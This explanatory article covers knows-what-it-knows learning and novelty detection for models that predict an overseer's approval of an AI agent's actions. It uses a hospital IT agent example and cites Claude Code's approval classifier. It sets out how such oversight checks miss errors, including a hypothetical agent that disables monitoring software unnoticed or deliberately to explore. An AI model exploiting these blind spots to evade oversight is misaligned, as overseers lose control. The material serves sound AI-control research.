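# Knows-what-it-knows learning and novelty detection for models of an overseer's approval

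## Predicting an overseer's approval, and the need to abstain

Knows-what-it-knows (KWIK) learning and novelty detection are two ways of getting a predictive model to abstain, or output "I don't know" (⊥), when it has no sound basis for a prediction. KWIK learning is a branch of learning theory and comes with proofs, while novelty detection is a family of practical tests for inputs unlike the training data. Both are relevant to controlling AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, moving files or sending messages. An agent's overseer is the person or group responsible for it, and would approve some actions and forbid others. The agent can send the overseer a question, called a query, before each action. It can also consult an approval model, a learned predictor of the overseer's verdict, and query the overseer only when the model abstains.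 The safety of this arrangement depends on the model abstaining when it should, because a wrong guess could let the agent take an action the overseer would forbid.

### Why predict approval instead of asking

An agent that asks about everything tires the person answering. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, by default required approval for every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, so nobody could start a large task and walk away. Many users probably also stopped reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts. In a controlled test, the company hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one prompt partway through each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while an automated classifier blocked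 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and the testers had no code of their own at stake, so real owners may do better. The decline over a session is the more telling result, since it suggests that each extra question lowers the value of later answers.

In August 2026 Anthropic began making the classifier the default. It blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Because this trigger only counts blocks, it does not identify actions that the classifier has no basis for judging. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

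Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, built a system closer to an approval model that abstains. They asked 205 people which personal data an AI assistant might share with which tools, then predicted each person's other decisions from that person's history and the choices of similar people. The predictions were right 85.1% of the time. When the system answered only above a strict confidence threshold, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it answered just 25.9% of the requests and left the rest to the user. Accuracy was 49.0% for one participant, who readily shared data about travel, health and the home but tended to refuse in finance, shopping and social life. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model applied this person's choices in one group of domains to the other.

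Commercial products often don't divide the work this way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites Michael and Roesner's comparison of five commercial agents, which found that users often have to choose between burdensome manual approval and automatic decisions by a language model. Jessica Taylor (posting as jessicat, 2016) had already described a middle course in *Reliable prediction*, which is to use a powerful but not especially reliable predictor of human answers where its predictions are dependable and collect the real answer everywhere else.

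A perfect predictor of the Anthropic testers' clicks would have let most of the dangerous commands through. An approval model should instead predict the verdict the overseer would give with time and attention, and it is wrong when its prediction differs from that verdict. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the same target as doing what a trusted human would have approved of given time to consider, and credits Paul Christiano with the term "approval-directed agents".

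### What an approval model takes in and gives out

A model of an overseer's approval takes a description of the situation and a proposed action, and outputs either a verdict (approve or reject) or a number from which a designer can derive one. The best-known kind is the reward model, which developers train on human preferences to give each response a numerical score. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the agent acted to maximise predicted reward while people compared pairs of short segments of its behaviour and supervised learning refitted the reward predictor to all the comparisons so far.

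For a language model the situation is the prompt and the action is the response. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the usual design takes a language model, adds a small linear layer on top of its internal representation of the text, and reads off one number. The Bradley-Terry formula links these numbers to human choices. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

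$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, with $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one, it reduces the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$. If one response scores 2 points higher than another, the predicted probability that people prefer it is about 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if they did choose it and 2.13 if they chose the other response, in which case training pulls the two scores towards the opposite order.

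The formula depends only on the difference between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the probabilities, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own. To judge a single action, a designer has to choose a cut-off or compare the action with a reference, such as doing nothing. The formula also has no output that represents ignorance. Equal scores give a probability of one half, which is a definite prediction that people would choose each response equally often. And the model returns a number for any text, however different from the comparisons it was trained on, so a designer who wants it to abstain has to add a way for it to do so.

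### Novel, uncertain, wrong

Suppose an agent runs a hospital's computers, and the hospital's IT director oversees it. The agent installs updates, moves records between servers, restarts machines and closes old accounts. An approval model has learned from the director's past verdicts. Every action the director approved was reversible (R) and recorded in the audit log (L). Every action the director rejected was neither reversible nor logged. No action in the data disabled the hospital's monitoring software (M).

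An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, meaning a source that produces the same kinds of case in the same proportions. It is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. A novelty detector computes a score for each input and flags those beyond a threshold as unlike the training data. The boundary between in-distribution and OOD inputs is less clear than these definitions suggest. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened photographs step by step. A network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%, but no step marks the point where the photographs became OOD.

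A novel input, an uncertain model and a wrong prediction can each occur without the other two, although designers often treat them as one condition.

Suppose the hospital buys a new make of scanner, and the agent proposes a reversible, logged change to its settings. Nothing like this change appears in the training data, but the model predicts approval with high confidence, and the director approves. The prediction was correct even though the input was novel, just as the network still got four-fifths of the mildly brightened photographs right. A detector that flags all such cases sends the overseer many needless queries.

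Now take a request to delete duplicate scans, worded so vaguely that copies may or may not exist. The training data contain plenty of vague requests like this one, some approved and some rejected. The model puts the chance of approval at 55%, and the director does approve. The model was uncertain about a perfectly familiar kind of input. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, call this label uncertainty: doubt about which known answer is right, as distinct from doubt about whether the input is of a known kind. They tested it on photographs that show several objects at once, where more than one label is correct. Image classifiers were much less sure of these than of other photographs from the same collection. Confidence scores could barely tell them from truly novel images, with an AUROC of about 0.6. (AUROC is the chance that a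 detector scores a random novel input as more novel than a random familiar one; 0.5 is guessing.)

The model can also be wrong about a familiar kind of request. Suppose the agent proposes a routine restart of a machine, reversible and logged, of a kind the director has approved hundreds of times. The model is 99% confident that the director will approve. The director refuses because a surgeon needs the machine this afternoon, which was not in the description. No novelty detector would help here. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector, which flagged every out-of-distribution image and no in-distribution image. In most of their tests with new kinds of object, it still missed more than 7% of the network's errors.

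They conclude that researchers should judge a monitor by whether it catches the model's errors, and they define the model's scope as the set of inputs that the model answers correctly. This is sound advice for evaluation, but nobody can compute an approval model's scope at the moment of decision, because that would require the verdict the agent is trying not to ask for. Designers use novelty and uncertainty as stand-ins for error because they are available at that moment.

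A novel input is harmful when the model makes a confident, wrong prediction about it. Li and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs that is shown an airplane. If the airplane shares the features that separate the two animals, the classifier may confidently label it as one of them. Predicting approval is different because any action, however strange, has a right answer among "approve" and "reject", while the classifier has no right label for an airplane. An approval model can therefore be right about an action unlike any it was trained on, but a run of such successes doesn't prove that the next novel action is safe.

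### Inductive ambiguity

The hospital agent now proposes to copy patient files to a new server, which is reversible, but by a route that skips the audit log. The model's prediction should depend on why the director approved the earlier actions, but the records don't establish the reason.

The set of rules that a learner considers possible is its hypothesis class. With two yes-or-no properties, R and L, there are four possible patterns and sixteen possible rules for sorting them. The training data fix the verdict on two patterns, which leaves four rules standing:

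| Action | Approve if reversible | Approve if logged | Approve if both | Approve if either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible and logged (seen) | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| Neither (seen) | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| Reversible, unlogged (new) | approve | reject | reject | approve |
| Irreversible, logged (new) | reject | approve | reject | approve |

More data of the same kind would not help, because a million more actions that are both or neither would leave the same four rules possible.

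Suppose the agent wants to switch off the monitoring software while it installs an update, and the step is both reversible and logged. All four rules approve, but their agreement is no evidence that the director would approve, because none of them takes M into account. If the hypothesis class also covers M, it contains 256 rules. The director's records are unchanged, and 64 of these rules fit them, with 32 approving the step and 32 rejecting it. Taylor and colleagues make the same point about classifiers that track their own uncertainty. Such a classifier can detect an ambiguity if it has the right variables, but having them is "quite difficult in practice".

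A machine learning parable, probably untrue, illustrates this. In the version that Taylor and colleagues retell, the US Army trains a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. It succeeds with so little data that the researchers grow suspicious. They find that it has learned to sort the pictures by brightness, because all the Soviet tanks stood in sunshine and all the American tanks under cloud. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects contradictory versions going back to 1992 and finds a probable origin in a speculative question that Edward Fredkin raised at a conference in the 1960s. Tom Dietterich told Taylor and colleagues about a similar case in his own laboratory, where a classifier distinguished types of bugs by the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides, because people had made the slides for different types on different days.

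Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a research problem from the parable in the Arbital article *Identifying ambiguous inductions*. A person looking at the labelled photographs might see several concepts the labeller could have in mind, such as tanks, sunny days or bright pictures, and would ask which one was meant. Yudkowsky called the problem of noticing such cases identifying "inductive ambiguities". Algorithms that choose their own questions usually do something different. One that had settled on brightness might show the user meaningless patterns of pixels at medium brightness. The user would answer "not tanks" each time, and the algorithm would conclude that only very bright pictures count, having precisely located the edge of the wrong concept. The hospital agent would make the same mistake if it asked the director fifty questions about exactly how reversible an action must be and none about an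 unlogged action.

A commenter on the Arbital entry objected that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could work out what a human would say about the rival classifications, so the real question was whether it had been built to care. The objection is stronger now that language models have been trained on enough text about computer security to treat the disabling of monitoring as suspicious. But general knowledge of people only partly predicts what one overseer will approve. Wu and colleagues' model predicted a person's decisions correctly 66.9% of the time when given only background facts such as age and attitudes to privacy. Adding the person's decisions on one to four earlier requests raised that to 77.7%.

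Taylor and colleagues want a learner that detects cases the training data leave highly under-determined and queries the user only when necessary. They seek a guarantee that "after a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." They acknowledge that this may seem extreme by the ordinary standards of machine learning, but argue that one small mistake in a safety-critical system can be catastrophic. For the same reason, they reject methods that promise to include the right answer 95% of the time. They cite KWIK learning as a precedent, in which the learner predicts only when all the remaining hypotheses agree.

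The hospital agent can easily meet the demand with only two properties. One query about a reversible, unlogged action eliminates two of the four remaining rules, and one about an irreversible, logged action leaves a single rule. That rule correctly predicts the director's answer in every later case, provided that the director's true rule was among the original sixteen. Including M raises the number of unseen patterns from two to six. With twenty properties there are more than a million patterns, and a learner that treats every rule as possible would need a separate answer for each.

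## The knows-what-it-knows framework and its algorithms

KWIK learning formalizes the demand for a learner that makes no significant mistakes and asks only when it has to. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, defined the problem: a program must either predict accurately or output ⊥ ("I don't know"), and may output ⊥ only a limited number of times. Strehl and Littman had coined the name slightly earlier, in *Online Linear Regression and Its Application to Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, for algorithms that track whether their own predictions are accurate enough to use. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, find the underlying idea in 1980s work on "reliable learning".

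### The protocol

The definition starts with a set of inputs $X$, a set of outputs $Y$ and a hypothesis class $H$, whose members are rules that assign an output to every input. In the hospital an input is a proposed action, and the output is "approve" or "reject". Everything outside the learner goes by the name of the environment, which here covers both the director and the stream of actions that the agent proposes. The learner and the environment both know $H$ and two tolerances, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. A run then goes as follows:

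1. The environment picks a target rule $h^*$ from $H$ and keeps it hidden.
2. At each step the environment picks an input $x$ and shows it to the learner.
3. The learner outputs a prediction $\hat{y}$ or abstains (⊥).
4. If the learner predicts, $\hat{y}$ must lie within $\varepsilon$ of the true answer $y = h^*(x)$. A single prediction outside that margin makes the whole run a failure.
5. If the learner abstains, it observes the true answer, or a noisy version of it, and can learn from it.

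The probability of a failed run must be at most $\delta$, and the number of abstentions in a run must not exceed a limit $B(\varepsilon, \delta)$. Ideally, this limit is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the numbers that describe the size of $H$. Both conditions are needed because a learner could trivially avoid mistakes by always abstaining, or avoid abstentions by always guessing.

The environment is adversarial and may choose the target and every input in whatever way is worst for the learner. This assumption is useful even if the hospital's agent is not trying to trip up the approval model, because the actions it proposes depend on earlier verdicts and so do not come from a fixed distribution that a designer could describe beforehand. A guarantee that holds for the worst sequence of inputs also holds for the agent's sequence of actions.

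Under this protocol the learner gets an answer only when it abstains. That suits an approval model meant to spare the overseer questions, but the learner gets no correction after a wrong prediction. Sayedi and colleagues use a variant in which the learner sees the true answer after every step, whether or not it abstained. Under that variant, the hospital director would have to review every action afterwards.

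Li, Littman and Walsh assume the setting is realizable, meaning that the true rule is in the hypothesis class. They want the limit on abstentions to hold even when the true rule is outside the class, although the predictions need not be accurate then. A KWIK learner with the wrong hypothesis class must therefore stop abstaining within the same limit as one with the right class.

### PAC and mistake-bound learning

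Two older frameworks offer different guarantees. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the learner studies a batch of labelled examples and then predicts. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its error rate on new inputs from the same distribution must be at most $\varepsilon$. In mistake-bound learning, the learner predicts on every input and receives the correct label whenever it is wrong.

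| | PAC | Mistake bound | KWIK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of inputs | a fixed distribution | an adversary | an adversary |
| When labels arrive | in an initial batch | after each mistake | after each abstention |
| What the guarantee limits | the error rate on later inputs | the total number of mistakes | the number of abstentions, with no mistakes allowed |

In the PAC column, $\varepsilon$ is the share of inputs that the learner may get wrong, while in the KWIK column it is the largest error allowed in any prediction. A PAC approval model with an error rate of 0.1% could still let through one forbidden action in every thousand, and its guarantee no longer holds once the agent starts proposing other kinds of action. A mistake-bound model can handle a changing stream of actions, but it may still make mistakes years into its use, and it gives no warning before any of them.

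Any KWIK learner becomes a mistake-bound learner if it guesses wherever it would have abstained, and its limit on abstentions becomes a limit on mistakes. The reverse does not hold, and Li, Littman and Walsh show that some rules are exponentially harder to learn when the learner may not guess.

### The enumeration algorithm

The simplest KWIK learner memorises answers: it abstains on each new input, stores the answer it is then given, and repeats that answer if the same input appears again. It therefore abstains at most once per possible input, which is still far too often when actions have many properties. To abstain less often, a learner has to assume something about the rule it is learning.

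The enumeration algorithm starts with a finite hypothesis class $H$. It keeps a version space $V$, the set of hypotheses consistent with every answer seen so far, which initially equals $H$. For each input $x$, it computes the prediction of every hypothesis in $V$. If all the predictions agree, the algorithm outputs that prediction. Otherwise, it abstains, observes the true answer $y$, and removes from $V$ every hypothesis that did not predict $y$.

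When the answers are free of noise and the true rule is in $H$, this algorithm never makes a mistake and abstains at most $|H| - 1$ times. The proof has two short parts:

- **No mistakes.** The true rule $h^*$ always predicts the true answer, so the algorithm never removes it. When all the hypotheses in $V$ agree, $h^*$ is among them, and the output they agree on is correct.
- **At most $|H|-1$ abstentions.** The algorithm abstains only when two hypotheses in $V$ disagree. At least one of them is wrong about $x$, so each abstention removes at least one hypothesis. $V$ starts with $|H|$ members and always keeps $h^*$, so this can happen at most $|H|-1$ times.

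Enumeration's advantage over memorisation depends on how much the hypothesis class rules out. Li, Littman and Walsh imagine a bar with $n$ regular customers. One of them, the troublemaker, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict from the guest list whether a fight will break out. With ten customers there are 1,024 possible guest lists, and the memorising learner might have to abstain on every one. But assuming there is exactly one troublemaker and one peacemaker leaves only 90 possible pairs, so enumeration needs at most 89 abstentions.

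The learner can reach the limit of $|H|-1$ abstentions because it does not choose its inputs. Sayedi and colleagues give the example of intervals. Suppose the director approves any transfer of up to some number of records, and the cut-off could be anything from 0 to 99, which makes 100 possible rules. If the learner could choose its questions, it would halve the range each time and finish in seven questions. But if the true cut-off is 0 and the agent happens to propose transfers of 99 records, then 98, and so on down to 1, each rejection removes only one rule and the learner abstains 99 times.

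A majority vote over the version space avoids all these questions. Each time the majority is wrong, at least half of the hypotheses are eliminated, so a version space of 1,024 hypotheses produces at most ten mistakes and no abstentions. Enumeration abstains if even one hypothesis disagrees with the rest. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) links KWIK to disagreement-based active learning, in which a program receives a stream of inputs and requests labels for those on which the surviving hypotheses disagree.

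### The hospital run

The four rules that fit the director's records are R (reversible), L (logged), R∧L (both) and R∨L (either). Each action is a pair of digits, where (1,0) means reversible but not logged. In this example, the director's real rule is R∧L, and the agent proposes one action for each possible pair.

| Action (R, L) | Rules that approve | Rules that reject | Output | Director's answer | Version space afterwards |
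|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | all four | none | approve | not needed | R, L, R∧L, R∨L |
| (0,0) | none | all four | reject | not needed | R, L, R∧L, R∨L |
| (1,0) | R, R∨L | L, R∧L | ⊥ | reject | L, R∧L |
| (0,1) | L | R∧L | ⊥ | reject | R∧L |

The learner answers half the cases while it still has four candidate rules, because the rules only need to agree on the case at hand. It abstains twice, within the limit of three, and after that predicts every verdict correctly.

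Now suppose the director would also refuse anything that disables the monitoring software (M), so that the true rule is R∧L∧¬M, where ¬ means "not". A learner whose rules mention only R and L represents the proposal to switch off monitoring during an update as another (1,1). The learner approves it without abstaining, and the agent switches the monitoring off.

No later query will expose the error. R∧L and R∧L∧¬M differ only on actions that are reversible and logged but disable monitoring, and the learner never asks about those. Every answer it receives therefore matches R∧L's prediction, so it can go on approving the step indefinitely, having abstained twice.

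The enumeration algorithm would detect a wrong hypothesis class if its version space became empty, since the true rule could not then have been in $H$. With yes-or-no verdicts, this never happens. The learner abstains only when some surviving rule says "approve" and another says "reject", so at least one rule survives whichever answer the director gives. When the rules agree, the learner receives no answer that could contradict them. In the variant of Sayedi and colleagues, where the learner is told the truth after every prediction, the director's objection would eliminate all four rules and reveal the problem, but only after the agent had disabled the monitoring.

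Adding the rule R∧L∧¬M to the class would have prevented this. On the monitoring step, four rules would approve and one would reject, so the learner would abstain, whereas a majority vote would still approve. Requiring unanimity therefore protects against a wrong approval only if the class includes at least one rule that rejects the step.

### Linear rules

A hypothesis class can be infinite and still need few abstentions. Li, Littman and Walsh illustrate this with an agent that travels repeatedly from a start to a finish along one of three paths. Three numbers describe each stretch of path, and its cost is a weighted sum of them. The weights, which the agent does not know, are $w = (1, 2, 0)$. All three paths include four stretches described by (1,1,1), which cost 3 each, and they differ in the rest:

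| Path | Remaining stretches | True cost | Estimate with weights (1,1,1) | Cost deducible after one trip on the middle path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | (0,0,1) twice | 12 | 14 | unknown |
| Middle | (1,0,0) | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | (0,1,1) and (0,0,0) | 14 | 14 | 14 |

The agent tries the middle path first because it has the fewest stretches. It learns that (1,1,1) costs 3 and (1,0,0) costs 1. An ordinary regression might fit both observations perfectly with the weights (1,1,1). By that estimate the middle path has the lowest cost, so the agent keeps taking it and never learns that the top path costs less.

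A KWIK learner instead asks which costs the observations determine. The agent has never crossed a stretch described by (0,1,1), but

$$(0,1,1) = (1,1,1) - (1,0,0),$$

so its cost must be $3 - 1 = 2$ whatever the weights are. A stretch described by (0,0,0) must cost nothing. The bottom path therefore costs 14, and the agent can rule it out without trying it. No combination of the two observed descriptions gives (0,0,1), so the cost of the top path could be anything, and here the learner abstains. If the agent provisionally treats the unknown cost as zero, it tries the top path next, finds that (0,0,1) really does cost nothing, and can then work out all three weights.

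In general, an input's answer is known if and only if the input is a weighted sum of inputs already observed, meaning that it lies in their span. Each abstention adds an input from outside the span, which increases the span's dimension by one. With $d$ numbers per input, this can happen at most $d$ times, even though the function being learned has infinitely many possible weights.

Whether a stretch's cost is known has little to do with how close the stretch is to those the agent has observed. After the first trip, the cost of a stretch described by (50,50,50) is known to be 150, although nothing observed is near it. A stretch described by (1,1,1.1) is very close to a familiar one, but its exact cost is unknown because it lies outside the span. If the third weight were very large, the two costs could differ greatly. These deductions are valid because the costs are linear. An overseer's approval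 may not be linear, since an overseer who tolerates one restart and one copied file may still object to fifty of each.

Li, Littman and Walsh also give an example in which the learner must predict the distance from any point on a plane to a hidden point. The first answer places the hidden point on a circle, and a second usually narrows it to the two points where two circles cross. The learner doesn't yet know which of the two is right, but it can already predict the distance from any point on the line through its first two inputs, because every point on that line is equally far from both candidates. A third answer, from anywhere off that line, identifies the hidden point.

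### Noisy answers

Overseers are not perfectly consistent, and a description of an action may leave out something that decides the verdict. In the hospital example, the director approves some of the vague requests to delete duplicate scans and rejects others. If nothing in the descriptions separates the two groups, a learner can at best predict the probability of approval, and it can learn very little about that probability from a single answer.

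Li, Littman and Walsh treat this as the problem of learning the bias of a coin. The learner abstains for the first $T$ tosses and then predicts the share of heads it has seen. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent trials, limits the chance that this share is off by more than $\varepsilon$ to $2e^{-2T\varepsilon^2}$. Setting that equal to $\delta$ gives

$$T = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

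For an error of at most 0.05 with 99% probability, $T = 200 \times \ln 200$, or about 1,060 abstentions. Halving the permitted error to 0.025 quadruples this to about 4,240. Reducing the chance of failure from 1% to 0.1% instead raises it only to about 1,520.

A coin learner estimates one probability, for one kind of request. To cover several kinds, the learner can run a separate coin learner for each and divide the permitted failure probability among them. With twenty kinds, each coin learner needs about 1,660 answers, so the director could have to answer about 33,000 queries in all. The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent and that the probability stays the same. A director who becomes stricter after a security incident, or careless after 500 questions, violates both assumptions.

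Once it has its answers, the coin learner might output 0.55 for the vague requests and never abstain on them again. This is correct under the definition, because the true probability is close to 0.55. In KWIK learning, ⊥ expresses only epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty about which model is correct that more data would reduce. Label uncertainty remains in the prediction, so the designer needs a separate rule for what the agent should do when the probability of approval is 55%.

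Noise also complicates the linear case, because a small error in each observed answer can grow when the learner combines several answers. Strehl and Littman's algorithm predicts only if the new input passes two tests, and otherwise abstains. The first test expresses the new input as a combination of earlier inputs and checks that the coefficients are small, so that the noise averages out over many observations. The second checks that the new input has almost no component in directions that the earlier inputs hardly covered. With $n$ numbers per input, the limit on abstentions grows roughly as $n^3/\varepsilon^4$, compared with $n$ when there is no noise, so halving the permitted error $\varepsilon$ multiplies the limit by about sixteen.

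Walsh, Szita and colleagues (2009), in *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression*, replaced the two tests with one. Let the rows of a matrix $D$ be the inputs on which the learner has abstained so far, and let

$$Q = (I + D^{\top}D)^{-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The learner predicts on a new input $x$ if the length of the vector $Qx$ is below a threshold $\alpha$, and otherwise abstains. Suppose that every query so far has been about the same input $x$, of length 1. After $m$ answers the length of $Qx$ is $1/(1+m)$, so it falls to 0.1 after nine answers and 0.01 after ninety-nine. For an input at right angles to $x$ it is still 1, and the learner abstains.

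The number of abstentions is limited because they use up a fixed supply. The trace of $Q$, the sum of its diagonal entries, starts at $n$ and always stays positive. Each abstention on an input of length at most 1 reduces it by

$$\frac{\lVert Qx\rVert^2}{1 + x^{\top}Qx} \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha^2}{2},$$

so there can be fewer than $2n/\alpha^2$ abstentions. With three numbers per input and a threshold of 0.1, that is fewer than 600. The harder question is how small $\alpha$ must be for the predictions to be accurate. Walsh and colleagues gave a total that improved on Strehl and Littman's by a factor of about $n^2$, although a later refinement of the analysis put the two algorithms roughly level.

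The matrix $Q$ depends only on which inputs the learner has asked about, not on the overseer's answers. If the director's scores are not linear, the learner will therefore stop abstaining on the same schedule as it would if they were linear, even if the answers repeatedly contradict the fitted weights.

### Combining several hypothesis classes

A designer who is unsure which class contains the true rule can run a KWIK learner for each class and combine them. The union algorithm of Li, Littman and Walsh shows every input to all the learners and predicts only when they all make the same prediction. If any learner abstains, the algorithm abstains too and passes the answer it receives to that learner. If they all predict but disagree, it abstains and then discards every learner that was wrong.

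With $k$ classes and noise-free answers, the number of abstentions is at most

$$(k-1) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} B_i,$$

where $B_i$ is the limit for the $i$-th learner. Each abstention occurs either because one of the learners abstained, which the sum covers, or because they disagreed, which removes at least one of them and can happen at most $k-1$ times. If every class contains just one rule, no learner ever needs to abstain by itself, and the algorithm reduces to enumeration.

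In the paper's example, one learner assumes that the output is the distance from $x$ to an unknown number, and the other assumes that the outputs lie on a straight line. Both abstain on the input 2, whose answer is 2, and on the input 8, whose answer is 4. These answers leave each learner with only one possible rule, since the unknown number must be 4 and the line must have slope 1/3. On the next input, 1, the distance learner predicts 3 and the line learner predicts 5/3. Because the predictions differ, the union algorithm abstains, learns that the answer is 3, and drops the line learner.

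Both learners made definite predictions for that third input. The line learner had followed its procedure correctly and, on its own, would have predicted 5/3 without abstaining. Only its disagreement with a learner that used a different hypothesis class exposed the error. In the hospital example, pairing the four rules about R and L with a second class that contains R∧L∧¬M would expose the error about the monitoring step in the same way. The guarantee still requires one of the classes to contain the truth, because two learners that both ignore monitoring would both predict approval. Ensembles of neural networks use disagreement similarly, but without a proof that any member is right.

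Noise makes elimination slow, because one surprising answer no longer proves a learner wrong. The noisy version of the algorithm adds up each learner's squared errors on the inputs where their predictions differ substantially, and after enough of these it drops the learner with the larger total. For two learners, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the formula allows about 18,000 abstentions for this comparison alone. This is the worst case, where the two predicted probabilities never differ by much more than 0.05. If they differed by 0.5 each time, about 180 answers would be enough to separate them under the same inequality.

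### Origins in exploration

The framework came from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial which actions bring the most reward. The agent must decide when to use what it has learned and when to try something new. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, solved this with a deliberately false model of the world. The model has an entry for each action in each situation, and every entry starts out marked "unknown" and assigned the highest possible reward. Once the agent has tried an action often enough in that situation, it marks the entry "known" and replaces the false values with the frequencies it observed.

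The agent always follows the plan that is best according to this model. If the plan stays among known entries, it is close to the best plan in reality. If it does not, the agent has a good chance of reaching an unknown entry and learning something. The number of entries to learn is limited, so the agent behaves badly for a limited number of steps.

Li, Littman and Walsh identified what this argument requires of the learner. Its predictions must be accurate whenever it makes them, and it must eventually stop abstaining. In R-max, a separate coin learner for each transition from one situation to another meets these requirements. Strehl and Littman's regression extends this to problems with infinitely many situations, where a table would be useless.

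The older frameworks could not serve this purpose. PAC guarantees assume a fixed distribution, but an exploring agent's choices determine what data it sees. A mistake-bound learner needs someone to correct its mistakes, and the agent that settled on the middle path would never have received a correction, because its error kept it away from the evidence. Similarly, when an approval model wrongly predicts a rejection, the agent drops the action and nobody finds out that the overseer would have allowed it.

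Walsh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated stock-trading task with three sectors of two stocks each, running every method twenty times for 250 steps. Agents that combined the team's regression method with optimism about unknown rewards learned fastest. Ordinary regression without exploration took longer, and ordinary regression with occasional random actions never found the correct model. These results suggest that exploring where the learner abstains works better than exploring at random. However, the task is small and its rewards are linear, so the experiment is weak evidence about larger tasks or nonlinear rewards.

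An approval model has to use abstention in the opposite way from R-max. When an entry is unknown, an R-max agent tries the action to find out what happens. A hospital agent built like that would switch off the monitoring software precisely because it couldn't predict what the director would think. The same KWIK learner can serve both purposes, since the definition requires only that an answer follow each abstention. An exploring agent gets the answer by taking the action, which may turn out badly, while an overseen agent gets it from a person before acting, which takes that person's time and attention.

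## What the guarantee costs, and weaker guarantees that cost less

A KWIK learner never guesses, so for some simple hypothesis classes it must ask an enormous number of questions. Researchers have therefore looked for weaker guarantees that require fewer questions. Each relies on assumptions about the overseer's rule, the actions the agent proposes or the feedback it gets, and only some of these assumptions can hold for an approval model.

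### Why certainty is expensive

A conjunction, such as the hospital rule R∧L∧¬M, is a rule that approves an action only if the action meets every condition on a list. Li, Littman and Walsh use conjunctions of $n$ yes-or-no properties to show how far KWIK and mistake-bound learning can differ. A mistake-bound learner makes at most $n+1$ mistakes, while a KWIK learner may have to abstain on the order of $2^{n/2}$ times.

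| Properties | Mistakes (mistake-bound learner) | Abstentions (KWIK learner) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | at most 21 | about 1,000 |
| 40 | at most 41 | about 1,000,000 |

The mistake-bound learner starts with a list of all $2n$ possible conditions. The list requires every property to be both present and absent, so the learner at first rejects every action. Whenever it wrongly rejects an action, it deletes the conditions that the action failed. The first mistake deletes exactly $n$ conditions, and each later mistake deletes at least one of the $n$ that remain.

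To see why a KWIK learner needs so many more answers, suppose the director's true rule requires all of twenty properties. Group the properties into ten pairs, and let the agent propose only actions that have exactly one property from each pair. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ such actions, and the director rejects them all. But before each answer, the learner cannot rule out a rule that requires only the ten properties the current action has, because every earlier rejected action lacked at least one of them. That rule approves the current action and the true rule rejects it. Both fit the earlier answers, so the learner abstains on all 1,024 actions. If the agent proposed every action with exactly ten of the twenty properties, the same argument would give 184,756 abstentions.

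The difference arises because an approval is much more informative than a rejection. An approval shows that every condition the action failed is unnecessary, while a rejection shows only that the action failed at least one necessary condition. The mistake-bound learner predicts rejection by default and learns from the approvals it failed to predict, whereas the KWIK learner has to ask about each rejection.

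The mistake-bound learner errs only by refusing actions the director would approve, because its list always includes every condition on the director's list. Twenty-one wrongful refusals and no dangerous approvals would be an excellent record for an approval model. But the learner improves only if someone corrects its wrongful refusals, and if the director reviews every refusal to find them, a thousand reviews replace the thousand questions. Li, Littman and Walsh mention a related setting called apple tasting, in which feedback follows only one of the two predictions. An approval model often gets feedback only after approvals, which is less useful here because all of this learner's errors are refusals.

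Only some of the abstentions are due to the adversary. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, consider rules with a single cut-off, like the director's limit on the size of a transfer. If the cut-off can be any real number, an adversary can keep proposing sizes between the largest known to be allowed and the smallest known to be forbidden, which forces a learner that never errs to abstain forever. If the sizes come independently from one fixed distribution, the expected number of abstentions in $T$ rounds is at most $2 \log T$, or about 18 in 10,000 rounds.

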